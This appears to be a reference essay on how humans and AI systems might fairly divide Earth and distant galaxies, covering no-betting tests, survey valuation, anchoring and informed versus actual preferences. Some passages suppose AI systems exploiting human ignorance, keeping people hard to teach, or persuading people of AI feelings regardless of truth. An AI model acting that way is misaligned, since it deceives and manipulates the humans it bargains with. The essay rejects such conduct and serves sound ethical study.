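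Humans and AI systems could need insurance of this kind against a contest in which the winner takes everything. (This example is also this reference's own.) Suppose that, as with the cake, getting nothing is worth 0 to each side, getting half is worth 20 and getting everything is worth 30. Humans think they have a 50% chance of winning, and the AI systems think theirs is 60%. These beliefs are incompatible, but both sides prefer an even split, worth 20, to a contest, which humans expect to be worth 15 to them and the AI systems expect to be worth 18 to them. Both would also prefer the split if they agreed that their chances were equal. A rule that required identical beliefs would forbid this agreement and leave them to fight.

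Real agreements are likely to mix insurance with betting. Brunnermeier and colleagues consider traders whose incomes move in opposite directions, so each could insure the other. If the traders' beliefs differ, they trade past the point where their risks cancel.

The no-betting test can miss a bet that is combined with insurance. Suppose humans and AI systems agree to an even split, but add a clause that moves a quarter of the total from one side to the other depending on an unrelated event. Each side is 90% sure that the event will go its way. If utility rises evenly between the points given, three-quarters of the total is worth 25 and one-quarter is worth 10, so each side expects 23.5 with the clause, compared with 20 from the even split alone, and welcomes it. If both sides instead thought the contest and the event were each a coin toss, they would expect 17.5 from the package and 15 from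 fighting. The package therefore passes the test when compared with a contest, but fails when compared with the plain even split. A judge should test every clause against the same agreement without it.

Even then, the test may reject too much. In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that it may be too narrow for people who cannot settle on a single probability for each event, as is surely true of many people thinking about the distant future.

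Both tests also miss the mistake about distant resources in the previous section. In one version, humans thought there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that they had a use for galaxies worth 1,000 points. Suppose the AI systems know that this use exists. Compared with an even split of everything, a deal that leaves humans only the near resources benefits the AI systems whether or not the use exists, and it benefits humans by their own beliefs. Both sides therefore gain under the humans' belief, so the deal passes the no-betting test. It is also belief-neutral efficient, because it stays Pareto efficient even if the use is certain to exist. If humans have never thought of the use, the tests hardly apply, since Gilboa and colleagues assume that the parties agree on the list of things that might be true. To object to this deal, a judge would need some idea of how much of the distant resources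 people would claim if they knew what the AI systems know.

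## Would better-informed people claim more?

In the running example, humans value all the distant resources at 1 point. That figure is a guess at what people would say now, and there is no market price to check it against. Economists have long asked people to price other things that nobody sells, but the answers become unreliable when the thing is very large or unfamiliar.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

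In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Much of the harm was to wildlife that most Americans would never see. Economists often price such harm by *contingent valuation*, which means surveying households about what they would pay to prevent it. Exxon expected the authorities to use this method against it and paid for research into its accuracy.

Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, tested whether people offer more money to save more birds. In 1991, recruiters stopped shoppers at two malls in the Atlanta area and collected 1,205 questionnaires about waterfowl that die in ponds of waste oil. The shoppers read about a rule that would make owners cover the ponds with wire netting, which would raise prices for households. The netting would save about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds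 a year, depending on the version of the questionnaire they happened to get. They then stated the most their household would agree to pay each year.

| Birds saved each year | Mean offer | Median offer | Mean offer per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

The means come from the 855 answers left after the researchers removed those they judged invalid. Most of their tests found no significant difference between the groups. One statistical model estimated a mean of $123 for 200,000 birds, against about $80 for the smaller numbers, but the difference was only marginally significant and the model fitted the answers less well than a simpler one. In a companion survey on oil spills, households offered more on average to limit the damage from small spills ($144) than to limit the damage from small and large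 spills together ($95).

Early interviews suggested that many people were estimating what a programme would cost rather than what it was worth to them, and that several worried children might fall into the ponds. The researchers reworded the questionnaire to deal with both problems.

If people value galaxies the way these shoppers valued birds, the 1 point in the running example is not a value per galaxy. People might give the same 1 point to a thousand galaxies as to a billion. AI systems could then offer them a thousand and keep the rest, and people would feel they had received nearly everything of value out there. The application to galaxies is this reference's own.

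### Replies from defenders of such surveys

Exxon stood to gain from a poor result. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, writes in a foreword to the 2010 edition that the team chose its questions without guidance from the company. In the same edition, Desvousges recalls that the team's proposal responded to a list of research ideas from Exxon. He also says he was surprised that the survey failed such a simple test.

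A better reply is that the questionnaire described the deaths as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent" of the 8.5 million birds in the region. Shoppers who paid attention to the percentages saw small numbers that looked much alike, so they had less reason to vary their offers than the raw counts suggest.

Boyle also points out that each shopper saw only one number of birds, whereas people in a shop can compare a small packet with a large one before deciding what each is worth. Many economists have since moved to *choice experiments*, in which the same person compares several options. Boyle cites one study that found people more sensitive to quantity in this format, but he adds that choice experiments may exaggerate what people would really pay even more than the older surveys do.

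The bird study also surveyed people at only two shopping malls, whereas *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) asked a national sample of American households what they would pay to prevent another spill like the *Exxon Valdez*. Richard Carson reviewed tests for insensitivity to quantity in 1997 and found that most surveys passed. Such insensitivity is a common danger, but careful design can reduce it.

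Surveys are most accurate for goods that people know well. Desvousges and his team describe a study in Laramie, Wyoming, in which interviewers asked 144 households how many pints of strawberries they would buy at various prices. The answers were statistically indistinguishable from real demand. Surveys about galaxies would probably be less accurate, because the people in Laramie had presumably all eaten strawberries, but nobody has owned a galaxy.

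### Prices from social security numbers

People's valuations can also depend on numbers unrelated to the goods. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) showed this in several experiments, one of them with business students. According to HuffPost's *The Fallacy of Supply and Demand*, a first-person account by one of the researchers, 55 MIT students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers. They then said whether they would pay that many dollars for each of several products, such as wine, chocolates and computer equipment, and afterwards stated the most they would pay.

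The digits are effectively random, but they had a large effect on the prices. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, students with numbers in the lowest fifth priced a bottle of 1998 Côtes du Rhône at $8.64 on average, while those in the highest fifth priced it at $27.91.

The answers still looked orderly, because once people had priced one thing, they priced others sensibly in relation to it. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern "coherent arbitrariness". They found that experience with a good did not reduce the effect, and that markets did not necessarily remove it. In later work, the same three researchers found that students did not always know whether an experience was good or bad. Whether students offered to pay for a poetry reading or asked to be paid to sit through it depended on which option the researchers had mentioned first.

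Researchers dispute the size of the effect. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the manipulation in a 2012 article and found very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on the prices of lotteries. A random number will probably not triple the price of most things, but it seems more likely to affect the price people put on galaxies, because they have little else to base it on.

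In talks with AI systems, the first figure anyone mentions for the distant resources could determine how much people value them. If that figure is 1 point, people may then say that half of those resources are worth half a point and that a large galaxy is worth more than a small one. These answers would look like settled preferences because they are consistent, but they would all depend on the first figure.

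Opinion polls about space offer little help. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of Americans wanted NASA to make monitoring dangerous asteroids a top priority, while 12% said the same of sending astronauts to the Moon and 11% of sending them to Mars. This suggests that people care about space mainly for the sake of the Earth. But respondents were judging the priorities of one government agency, and someone who wants no money spent on Mars this year might still object to permanently giving away every star except the Sun.

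### What happens when people learn more

Political scientists have tried to find out what the public would think if it knew more. In a *deliberative poll*, a format developed by James Fishkin, researchers survey a random sample of people and give them balanced briefing papers. The participants then discuss the issues in small groups, question experts and answer the same survey again.

Opinions can change a lot. In a series of such polls for Texas electricity companies in the late 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. In 2019, 523 American voters met near Dallas for an event called America in One Room. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government bond fell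 from 62% to 21%. A control group of 844 people who did not attend changed their opinions much less, so news events in the meantime cannot explain the shifts.

A control group cannot show which part of the event changed people's minds. Participants received facts, but they also met strangers, listened to their stories and perhaps wanted to seem reasonable. A Republican who changed his mind after talking to an immigrant may have learned a fact about immigration or come to care more about immigrants. Only the first clearly fits the idea of informed preferences, which keeps basic values the same.

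A statistical method avoids the social pressure. In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Larry Bartels used surveys from six American presidential elections to compare well-informed and poorly informed voters who were alike in characteristics such as age, sex and income. He then predicted how each person would have voted if they had voted like the best-informed people with the same characteristics. If 60% of poorly informed young renters vote for a candidate but only 40% of well-informed ones do, the method gives every young renter a 40% chance of voting for that candidate.

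On average, a person's estimated chance of voting for a given candidate moved by about 10 percentage points. Many of these shifts cancelled out across the electorate, but sitting presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. Scott Althaus applied a similar method to policy opinions and estimated that a fully informed public would be more progressive on many social questions and more conservative about the scope of government. In these estimates, being better informed did not consistently lead people to demand more or less.

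The method assumes that well-informed and ill-informed people of the same kind want different things only because of what they know. That is doubtful, since young renters who read about politics may have wanted different things from other young renters to begin with.

The problem is worse for galaxies, because nobody belongs to the well-informed group. An astronomer knows how many stars a galaxy has, but not what owning a galaxy is like or what a mature technology could do with it. The same gap limits deliberative polls, because if only the AI systems know what a galaxy can be used for, they would have to supply the facts for the briefing papers. Both methods can show that present opinion is a poor guide to informed opinion, but neither can supply a value for *w*.

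In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked Americans whether the step from a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity to one that kills everyone is worse than the step from no catastrophe to one that kills 80%. Only about a quarter thought it was. The share rose to about half when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to about three-quarters when people read that humanity would otherwise have a long future far better than the present.

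A few sentences about what is at stake can make many people care more about the distant future. But those sentences also told people to assume that the future would be wonderful, which no adviser could promise. People can also say which catastrophe is worse without giving anything up, so their answers don't show how much of the Earth they would trade for a galaxy.

### Would the Earth be enough?

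Many wants fade once people have enough. A person can eat only so many dinners and live in only so many houses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls these values *resource-satiable* and points out that they would be easy to satisfy in a future with vastly more resources.

An example from Forethought shows how much this matters when people bargain. Two great powers each have a 50% chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources and a 50% chance of ending up with 1. If a power values every tenfold increase in resources equally, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units. If its preferences are *linear*, so that twice the resources are twice as good, the gamble is worth about 5,000. A power that sold its chance for 100 units and later came to have linear preferences would conclude that it had sold it for a fiftieth of its value.

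Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, propose a division that would suit people with satiable preferences. They would preserve the Earth and some region around it for humans and other life from Earth. They would use the rest of the reachable cosmos for what they call *radical optimization*, which means rearranging matter to produce as much moral value as possible. Bostrom made a similar proposal in 2014, under which humans would keep the Milky Way and nearly everything else would be rearranged to produce the most pleasure.

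Both sides of this compromise give up very little. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, and the universe has at least 100 billion galaxies, so leaving even a whole galaxy to humans would hardly reduce what remains to be optimized. Humans would lose some space missions and perhaps some astronomy, but they have sent only five probes towards interstellar space. Baum and Owe add that if the optimization went wrong and filled the cosmos with something worthless, Earth would still be there.

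The proposal does not show that informed people would want nothing beyond the Earth. Baum and Owe offer it as a compromise between moral views, and many people hold the view that gets the larger part. Under their proposal, humans also decide what counts as moral value in the distant region. One version divides that region among human factions so that each can pursue its own ideal. If AI systems took the region for purposes that humans found worthless, people who care about those ideals would get nothing from the compromise.

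If informed people had only satiable wants, *w* would stay near 1. It might even be lower, since some people may now give galaxies a point or two only because they sound grand.

### When twice as much is twice as good

*Better Futures*, a 2025 series of essays by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, contains an argument for a much larger *w*. Personal wants mostly bring diminishing returns, but many moral aims do not. On some moral views, for example, adding a second happy person is as good as adding the first, and so on for as long as the resources last. Very rich people would satisfy their personal wants long before they had used all their galaxies, so the value of the remaining galaxies to them would depend on their moral aims.

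MacAskill imagines a trade in which most people take the Milky Way and a smaller group who want to maximize total wellbeing take all the other reachable galaxies. The trade is possible only if humans hold those other galaxies, so an early deal that gives those galaxies to AI systems would rule it out.

MacAskill does not expect everyone to reach such aims through reflection. He suspects that most people today would be confused by the idea of reflecting on what is good, expect their present views to survive it, or regard their reflective selves as alien. Whether moral reflection should count towards a claim is a separate question, but if it doesn't, much of this argument for a larger *w* fails.

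Better information could lead some people to claim more for themselves, because personal wants can be linear, meaning that each additional galaxy is worth as much to the person as the last. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* suggests that a galaxy's energy could run its owner's mind. If so, someone who wanted to live as long as possible would want as many galaxies as possible once she learned this could be done, without any change in her values.

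Learning about a new use for resources does not always raise *w*, however. If the use needs few resources, such as curing a disease, the Earth and the Sun can supply them, and distant resources become no more valuable. A use raises *w* only if people want more of it than nearby resources can provide. Better information would therefore lead people to claim more of the cosmos if they had some want that the solar system could not fill, but present surveys do not show how many people have such a want.

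A simple model shows how many it would take. (The model is this reference's own.) Suppose a fraction *m* of humanity has linear preferences and, like the AI systems, values the near resources at 1 point and the distant ones at 100. Everyone else values them at 100 and 1. If everyone counts equally, the average values are 100 − 99*m* for the near resources and 1 + 99*m* for the distant ones. Rescaling them so that the near resources are again worth 100 gives

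*w* = 100 × (1 + 99*m*)/(100 − 99*m*).

| Humans with linear preferences (*m*) | *w* | Part of the distant resources humans need for a proportional share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | none |
| 10% | 12 | none |
| 50% | 100 | none |
| 75% | 292 | 33% |
| 90% | 827 | 44% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 49.5% |

On this model, humans as a whole have no complaint about the original division unless more than half of them would have linear preferences if they were informed. But the people with linear preferences would have a serious complaint even if they were a minority. At *m* = 10%, the near resources are worth 89% of the total to humans on average, but only about 1% of it to these people. If humans are entitled to half of everything, and a tenth of them to a tenth of that half, then this minority could claim about 5% of the distant resources. The AI systems would still keep 94% of the total by their own valuation.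 If a compact treats humanity as one party, its drafters could easily overlook this small transfer.

The table also depends on scaling both groups to the same total of 101 points. Someone who valued resources strictly by the number of stars, and gave the Sun and its planets 100 points, would give the rest of the Milky Way alone at least 10 trillion. Averaging such figures without rescaling them would let a single person with such linear preferences outweigh everyone else on Earth. People who agreed on every fact about galaxies could therefore still disagree about *w* because they disagreed about how to weigh one person's preferences against another's.

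### Conceding more to AI systems

Learning more might also lead people to claim less. The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that humans see no value in what AI systems do with their share. Informed people might discover that AI systems can suffer or flourish, and come to care about them.

Baum and Owe are unsure whether humans should let something replace them if it is superior in every morally relevant respect, but they firmly reject favouring a species merely because of which species it is. People who came to share that view would find it hard to claim a galaxy only because they were human. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider digital minds that get far more wellbeing from resources than humans do. They suggest giving such minds 99.99% of everything and humans 0.01%, which could still make humans enormously rich by present standards.

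People who care about AI systems have less to gain from holding the distant resources themselves. Suppose informed humans value those resources at *w* points in human hands, and at a fraction *c* of that in the hands of AI systems. Humans then gain (1 − *c*) × *w* points by claiming them. This extension is again this reference's own. If *w* is 1,000 and *c* is one-half, humans gain 500 points and need 40% of the distant resources for a proportional share, instead of 45%. If *c* is 0.9, they gain 100 points, and the near resources alone are enough for a proportional share.

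People might instead want the galaxies as much as ever but decide they are not entitled to half of everything. Then *w* stays the same and the required share falls. At *w* = 1,000, humans who thought they deserved only a third of the total would need about 27% of the distant resources. A judge would have to know which change had occurred, because applying both corrections to the same concern would count it twice.

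Many people already take the interests of AI systems seriously. In a 2023 national survey by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues at the Sentience Institute, one in five American adults believed that some existing AI systems were sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. But 69% wanted to ban the development of sentient AI, so people can sympathize with AI systems and also be alarmed by them.

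Better information could also reduce the sympathy. If people learned that the AI systems on the other side of the bargain felt nothing, *c* might fall to zero and the human claim would rise again. The AI systems would gain a great deal if people believed that AI systems had feelings, so they have a motive to persuade people of this, whether or not it is true.

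## Should claims follow what people want now or what they would want if informed?

In the running example, the near resources are worth 99% of everything to humans as they now are, but only 9% to informed humans if *w* is 1,000. A judge who has to say whether humans got a fair share must choose between these figures. Economists have mostly worked with actual preferences, because they can read them off what people choose. The economist John Harsanyi, who also wrote on ethics, thought this was a mistake when the aim is to find out what is good for people. (The applications to humans and AI systems below are this reference's own.)

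### A patient who asks for the wrong medicine

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has a bad case of pneumonia. The best medicine for him is A, but he mistakenly believes it is B, so he would ask for B, which would do nothing against his type of pneumonia. Harsanyi argues that ethics and welfare economics should go by Ron's informed preference, which is what he would choose if he knew the medical facts. In this case, that is A.

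Harsanyi's earlier essay, *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, explains why this need not mean overruling Ron. It defends a principle of *preference autonomy*, under which the ultimate test of what is good for a person can only be her own wants. When people want things that are bad for them, Harsanyi argues, those wants conflict with their own deeper preferences. He therefore distinguishes between *manifest* and *true preferences*. People show manifest preferences in their behaviour, and these may come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are in effect informed preferences, formed in the best state of mind for rational choice.

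Ron's case is persuasive because he is wrong only about how to get what he wants. He wants to get well, and A serves that goal better than B. Someone who values a galaxy only as scenery may be in the same position if she would love to live much longer and doesn't know that the galaxy's energy might help. Learning the facts would correct much less in the preferences of someone who simply loves the Earth.

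Harsanyi also does not let experts substitute their own wants for the patient's. He recalls that Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred suffering to losing the ability to think clearly. Harsanyi accepts such a decision when the patient has weighed the facts carefully. Likewise, humans who knew everything about galaxies might still ask only for the Earth.

His theory gives no weight to wants based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice, however well informed they are. People who wanted galaxies only to keep AI systems from having them would therefore gain no claim from that want.

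### Moral aims and stubborn tastes

Arneson's 1989 definition of ideally considered preferences excludes much more, because it counts only what a person prefers insofar as she seeks her own advantage. He imagines two people who could be equally well off with the same effort. One devotes herself to saving the whales and so satisfies fewer of her personal wants, but Arneson thinks equality gives her no claim to compensation.

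This restriction could make *w* much smaller, because much of the argument for a large *w* relied on moral aims, such as filling galaxies with happy people. Suppose informed humans would value the distant resources at 1,000 points, 900 for moral aims and 100 for their own longer and richer lives. On Arneson's definition, *w* is only 100, and the near resources alone are a proportional share. But a fair share does not have to be a share of personal welfare. Dworkin's castaways could spend their tokens on a chapel as well as a vineyard, whether or not their wants were selfish.

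Arneson also had to account for people who would not accept the correction. A share that suits a person's first-best preferences may be useless to her, as the volume of Shelley was to the friend who liked jug wine. His standard of equality therefore uses second-best preferences, which take into account her resistance to advice, the cost of educating her out of it, and how likely she is ever to get that education.

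These allowances make sense for a birthday present, which the friend will drink or read soon. They are less convincing for resources that could last billions of years, since someone who has no use for a galaxy today may find a use for one later. If human claims depended on how teachable people are, AI systems would also have an incentive to keep people hard to teach, since this could reduce those claims. A judge who used second-best preferences would therefore have to ignore any resistance that the other party had caused.

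### Two children and two medicines

Harsanyi and Arneson address what is good for one person. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* that informed preferences should also take priority when a decision affects several people and everyone agrees about the odds.

They imagine two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who will soon go blind. A stranger, Teresa, can make only one of two medicines and must give the same one to both boys. The first would leave both boys considerably impaired, unable to recognize a friend across the street. The second would give one boy, chosen by chance, perfect sight and leave the other severely impaired. Perfect sight has a utility of 1, the considerable impairment 0.8 and the severe one 0.65.

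| | If Adam is lucky | If Bill is lucky |
|---|---|---|
| Equal medicine | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 |
| Gamble | Adam 1, Bill 0.65 | Adam 0.65, Bill 1 |

The gamble gives each boy an expected utility of (1 + 0.65)/2 = 0.825, slightly more than the certain 0.8. If each boy had a guardian who cared only about him and knew only the odds, both guardians would ask for the gamble. Teresa could apparently tell each boy that she had done the best she could for him.

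Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that the guardians are there to represent the boys' interests, and a guardian who knows more does this better. Fully informed guardians would know which boy would be lucky. The lucky boy's guardian would ask for the gamble and the other would ask for the equal medicine. Teresa can't consult such guardians, but she can work out that they would disagree and how she would settle the disagreement. She gives extra weight to whoever is worse off, so she would side with the boy who would end up at 0.65 under the gamble. Whichever boy that is, she would choose the equal medicine, so she should choose it now.

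They call the rule behind this step the *principle of full information*. If you know that you would rightly rank two options the same way whatever the facts turned out to be, you should rank them that way now. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, supports this principle by imagining an omniscient being who shares your values. You would follow its advice if you could hear it, and sometimes you can work out the advice without hearing it.

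The result is stronger than the complaint about spurious unanimity, because the guardians' agreement fails to justify the gamble even though everyone agrees on the odds and both guardians want it for the same reason.

But the argument depends on how much Teresa dislikes inequality. If she added up the boys' utilities, she would choose the gamble, which gives a total of 1.65 against 1.6. Even if she multiplied them, which penalizes inequality, she would still choose the gamble, by 0.65 to 0.64. She would choose the equal medicine only if she had a fairly strong concern for the worse-off boy.

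Teresa might also think that having a chance matters in itself. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve leave open whether a bad outcome is less unfair if the person who suffers it had an equal chance of the good one. If it is, Teresa may rightly choose the gamble, and she would still choose it with full information. In a 1995 postscript to his article, Arneson discusses Brian Barry's example of a very unequal society where nurses secretly shuffle newborn babies, so that every child starts with the same chance of landing in a rich family. Arneson thinks the shuffle makes the society more just, though still far from just, so equal chances seem to matter but not enough to justify every outcome.

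### Where the principle runs out

The principle applies only if full information would favour the same option whatever the outcome. With Adam as the only patient, Teresa would choose the gamble if she knew he would be lucky and the certain 0.8 if she knew he would not. The principle therefore does not apply, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think she may reasonably go by his expected utility. Fleurbaey says the same of a population whose members would all have the same outcome, because a risk that creates no inequality is much like a risk to one person.

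This limit matters a lot for the distant resources. Suppose nobody, human or AI, knows whether *w* is 1 or 1,000. A judge compares the original division with one that also gives humans 45% of the distant resources. If *w* is 1, the addition gives humans less than half a point and takes 45 from the AI systems, so a fully informed judge would keep the original division. If *w* is 1,000, the addition brings humans up to half of the total, and an informed judge would favour it. Since nobody knows *w*, the principle can't be used to choose between the two divisions.

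It does rule out some pure bets, such as the one on the colour of the cake. A judge who cares about the worse-off person would prefer the even split whether the cake is red or green, so the judge can choose it before anyone sees the cake.

### When the other side already knows

In a variation on the case, Teresa knows before she chooses that Adam will get perfect sight and Bill the severe impairment. Bill's guardian does not know this, thinks the gamble is fair and approves it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that Teresa obviously could not justify the gamble to Bill by pointing to this approval, because she knows that the guardian gave it only out of ignorance. They add a version in which nobody knows the result, but Teresa could find out easily and at no cost. If she doesn't, she cannot use the guardian's approval to justify the gamble either.

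An AI system is in much the same position if it knows *w* is 1,000 and accepts all the distant resources from humans who think *w* is 1. It cannot cite their agreement as a reason to think the deal is good for them. The limit on the principle of full information does not help its case, because it already has the information. An AI system that could easily work out what a galaxy would do for people, but avoids the question, has no better defence.

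The comparison is imperfect, because Teresa is a benefactor and the AI system is on the other side of a bargain. Traders often profit from knowing more than the people they trade with. In 1815 a New Orleans merchant named Hector Organ learned early that the war between the United States and Britain was over, and bought tobacco before the news raised its price. The US Supreme Court held in 1817 that he had no duty to tell the seller, but it ordered a new trial on whether he had deceived the seller. This rule rewards people for gathering information, and a seller who loses on one cargo can be more careful with the next, but nobody will get a second chance to divide all the reachable galaxies. A bargain can also be legally valid without being a fair division, and Organ never claimed that his was one.

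Teresa also owns the medicine she gives away. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve rely on this when they consider adults who want the gamble for themselves. They argue that respect for autonomy requires deference only on choices that people have a right to make, and that neither adult has a right to decide how Teresa uses her medicine. They also doubt that following badly informed wishes promotes autonomy. But some of what would be divided between humans and AI systems rightfully belongs to the humans, so they do have a right to decide about it.

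The example therefore shows that the AI system cannot defend the deal by citing the humans' approval, but not that it or anyone else may impose a different deal on them. Teresa would not have to overrule Bill's guardian if she could tell him what she knows. Similarly, the AI system's first duty seems to be to tell the humans what it knows.

The answer also depends on whom the decider works for. In 2009 an American task force advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties. It judged that for each woman the expected harms modestly outweighed the benefits, although screening would have greatly helped those with undiagnosed cancer. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor acting as a woman's agent should not advise her against her own expected interest. But they think public officials are also responsible for how benefits are distributed, so officials should ask what is truly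 in each woman's interest. Anyone who approved a compact on behalf of all humanity would be more like a public official than a doctor.

### Authority over one's own life

People's right to run their own lives includes the right to make bad choices. Overriding a person's choice for her own good is *paternalism*, and a judge who replaces people's stated wants with corrected ones seems to be paternalistic toward all of them.

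Harsanyi argues that people value being free to choose, so a somewhat worse option, such as reading a novel instead of helping the poor, is still permissible if the value of free choice makes up the difference. The same reasoning can excuse people who sell a few galaxies for less than they are worth. But in the original division at *w* = 1,000, the humans' share is worth 450 points less to them than half of everything would be. To excuse that division, the freedom to make that one choice would have to be worth 450 points.

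A more serious problem is that actual people, not their idealized selves, receive the share. Fanciullo points out in *On Sense and Preference* that satisfying the wants of a perfectly rational version of someone might leave the actual person indifferent, or even deeply upset. The philosopher James Griffin added a condition to address this problem. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) illustrates it with a person who has no interest in quantum physics, although his fully informed self would want to study it. On Griffin's view, studying physics makes his life better only once he actually wants to do it.

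The running example shows how badly people could fare under a correct estimate of their informed preferences. Suppose *w* is 20,000. Everything together is then worth 20,100 points to informed humans, and 50.25% of the distant resources alone are worth half of that. A division could give humans this share of the distant resources and give the AI systems the rest, including the whole Earth. By the informed valuation, it would be efficient and proportional for both sides. By their present valuation, the people who had to leave the Earth would have kept about 0.5% of the total value.

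Defenders of informed preferences can reply that this is an unusual case, because a larger claim normally gives people more options without forcing them to use any. Humans who held 45% of the distant resources and still cared only about the Earth could let the AI systems use that share, whereas humans who had signed those resources away could not buy them back. This reply works when the informed claim adds to what people would otherwise have, but not when it takes away something they want now, as it does at *w* = 20,000. In that case, people should be able to veto the informed claim based on their actual preferences.

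### Consent that nobody gave

In a 1973 essay on John Rawls, Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weaker kind. Suppose a man did not know on Monday that his painting was valuable and would have sold it for $100 if asked. On Tuesday he learns its value. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday merely because he would have agreed on Monday.

Dworkin's point counts against letting an AI system take something from people on the grounds that they would have agreed if they had understood. In a 2017 article, the philosopher David Enoch gives hypothetical consent a limited role. He distinguishes two things people may want when they ask for autonomy, *sovereignty* (having the final say) and *non-alienation* (living a life that fits one's deepest commitments). An unconscious patient can't exercise sovereignty, but doctors who treat her as she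 would have wanted can still keep her from waking to a life that conflicts with her values. People who are conscious and taking part in a negotiation can speak for themselves, so their hypothetical consent gives nobody authority over them.

Informed preferences can measure what a share is worth without standing in for anyone's consent. Dworkin used them this way when he asked what insurance people would have bought, without supposing that they had actually bought any.

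Medical practice suggests a way to combine what people want now with what they would want if informed. A surgeon who hides a serious risk cannot rely on the patient's signature, since she might have refused if she had known. But he also may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if she would agree once she understood. Applied to a compact, this would make people's actual agreement necessary but not sufficient, since it could be undermined if they would have refused when informed. A missing fact would count only if it was important and the other side knew it or could easily have found it out. Otherwise almost any contract could fail, because people always lack some facts.

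### Responsibility for a bad bargain

Scanlon's *The Significance of Choice* (1986) starts from the familiar idea that it can make a crucial moral difference whether an outcome resulted from a person's own choice. In Arneson's example, two people with the same tastes, abilities and resources gamble for high stakes. One becomes rich and the other poor, and the loser has no claim to be made equal again. On this view, humans who sold the galaxies cheaply should live with the result. If a party could escape any deal by saying it would have chosen differently with better information, few would make deals with it, and it would have little reason to inform itself.

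However, people bear this responsibility only under certain conditions. Arneson points out that two people can face the same options but differ in how aware they are of them, how well they can choose among them and how firmly they can stick to a decision. Their opportunities are equal only if they are alike in these respects, something makes up for the difference, or they are themselves responsible for it. In his postscript, he compares such help to guardrails at the cliffs in national parks, which save some inattentive visitors even though alert visitors don't need them.

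People could not be blamed for missing a use of galaxies that only the AI systems had discovered. Their complaint would be much weaker if the AI systems had explained that use clearly and people had refused to listen. Even then, for most of the compact's duration, the people living under it would be people born after that refusal.

Scanlon's account of why choice matters supports the same conclusion. He thinks people want outcomes to depend on their choices partly because those choices usually predict what will satisfy them. If a diner cannot read the menu, his order is a rather poor predictor of what will satisfy him.

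### Preferences that people can state

People can say what they want now, and others can check whether they got it. This practical advantage of actual preferences may matter more than any of these arguments. Harsanyi concedes that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly, and there may be no single answer to what a person would want if informed. In a 1958 lecture, Isaiah Berlin warned that anyone who claims to know what people's "real" selves want can ignore or bully them in the name of those selves.

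Arneson shares some of this distrust. He thinks real governments will be "staggeringly ignorant" of how much satisfaction different people can expect, and that we might not want to give them the power to find out. He is willing to use people's shares of resources as a rough substitute, but he still holds that welfare is what ultimately matters.

Actual preferences are not perfectly observable either. In Fanciullo's example, Jill drinks water at dinner because she promised her husband to stay sober, so her choice does not show that she finds water more attractive than wine. Harsanyi mentions people who talk themselves into preferences because those preferences seem sophisticated. People may have no settled preference about galaxies, and the figure they give may come from the first number they heard.

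The argument that actual preferences are easier to check is much stronger for some resources than for others. People know what it is like to live on the Earth, so they can say with some authority that they would not sell it. When they say that a galaxy is worth 1 point, it is easy to check that they said so but very hard to know what they meant. The difficulty of estimating *w* is a reason to distrust any estimate, but it doesn't make the stated figure correct.

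### Claims that rest on neither

Both sides so far agree that a claim should follow somebody's preferences. Scanlon (1975) questions this in *Preference and urgency*. He calls a standard for comparing people's gains and losses *subjective* if it uses only their preferences, and *objective* otherwise. A man might be willing to go hungry to build a monument to his god. Others may still have a duty to feed him but no comparable duty to help with the monument, because hunger is more *urgent*, whatever he prefers. Scanlon admits that the reasons for using an objective standard seem inconclusive and may be circular.

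In a later article, *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, Scanlon (1986) suggests how people who want different things could agree on such a standard. They can look for general interests they share, such as food, shelter, education and the freedom to practise a religion. Simply saying "I would strongly prefer it" is a weak argument for a larger share. A person has to name the interest at stake, so that others can judge whether it supports a claim of justice.

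The best-known standard of this kind is Rawls's list of *primary goods*, the things people need whatever else they want. *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982) lists the basic liberties, free movement and choice of occupation, the powers of public office, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. Rawls compares a man content with milk, bread and beans to another distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes, and argues that the second man's distress gives him no claim to a larger income. Citizens can judge whether the shares are just by looking at public institutions and incomes, without measuring how satisfied anyone is.

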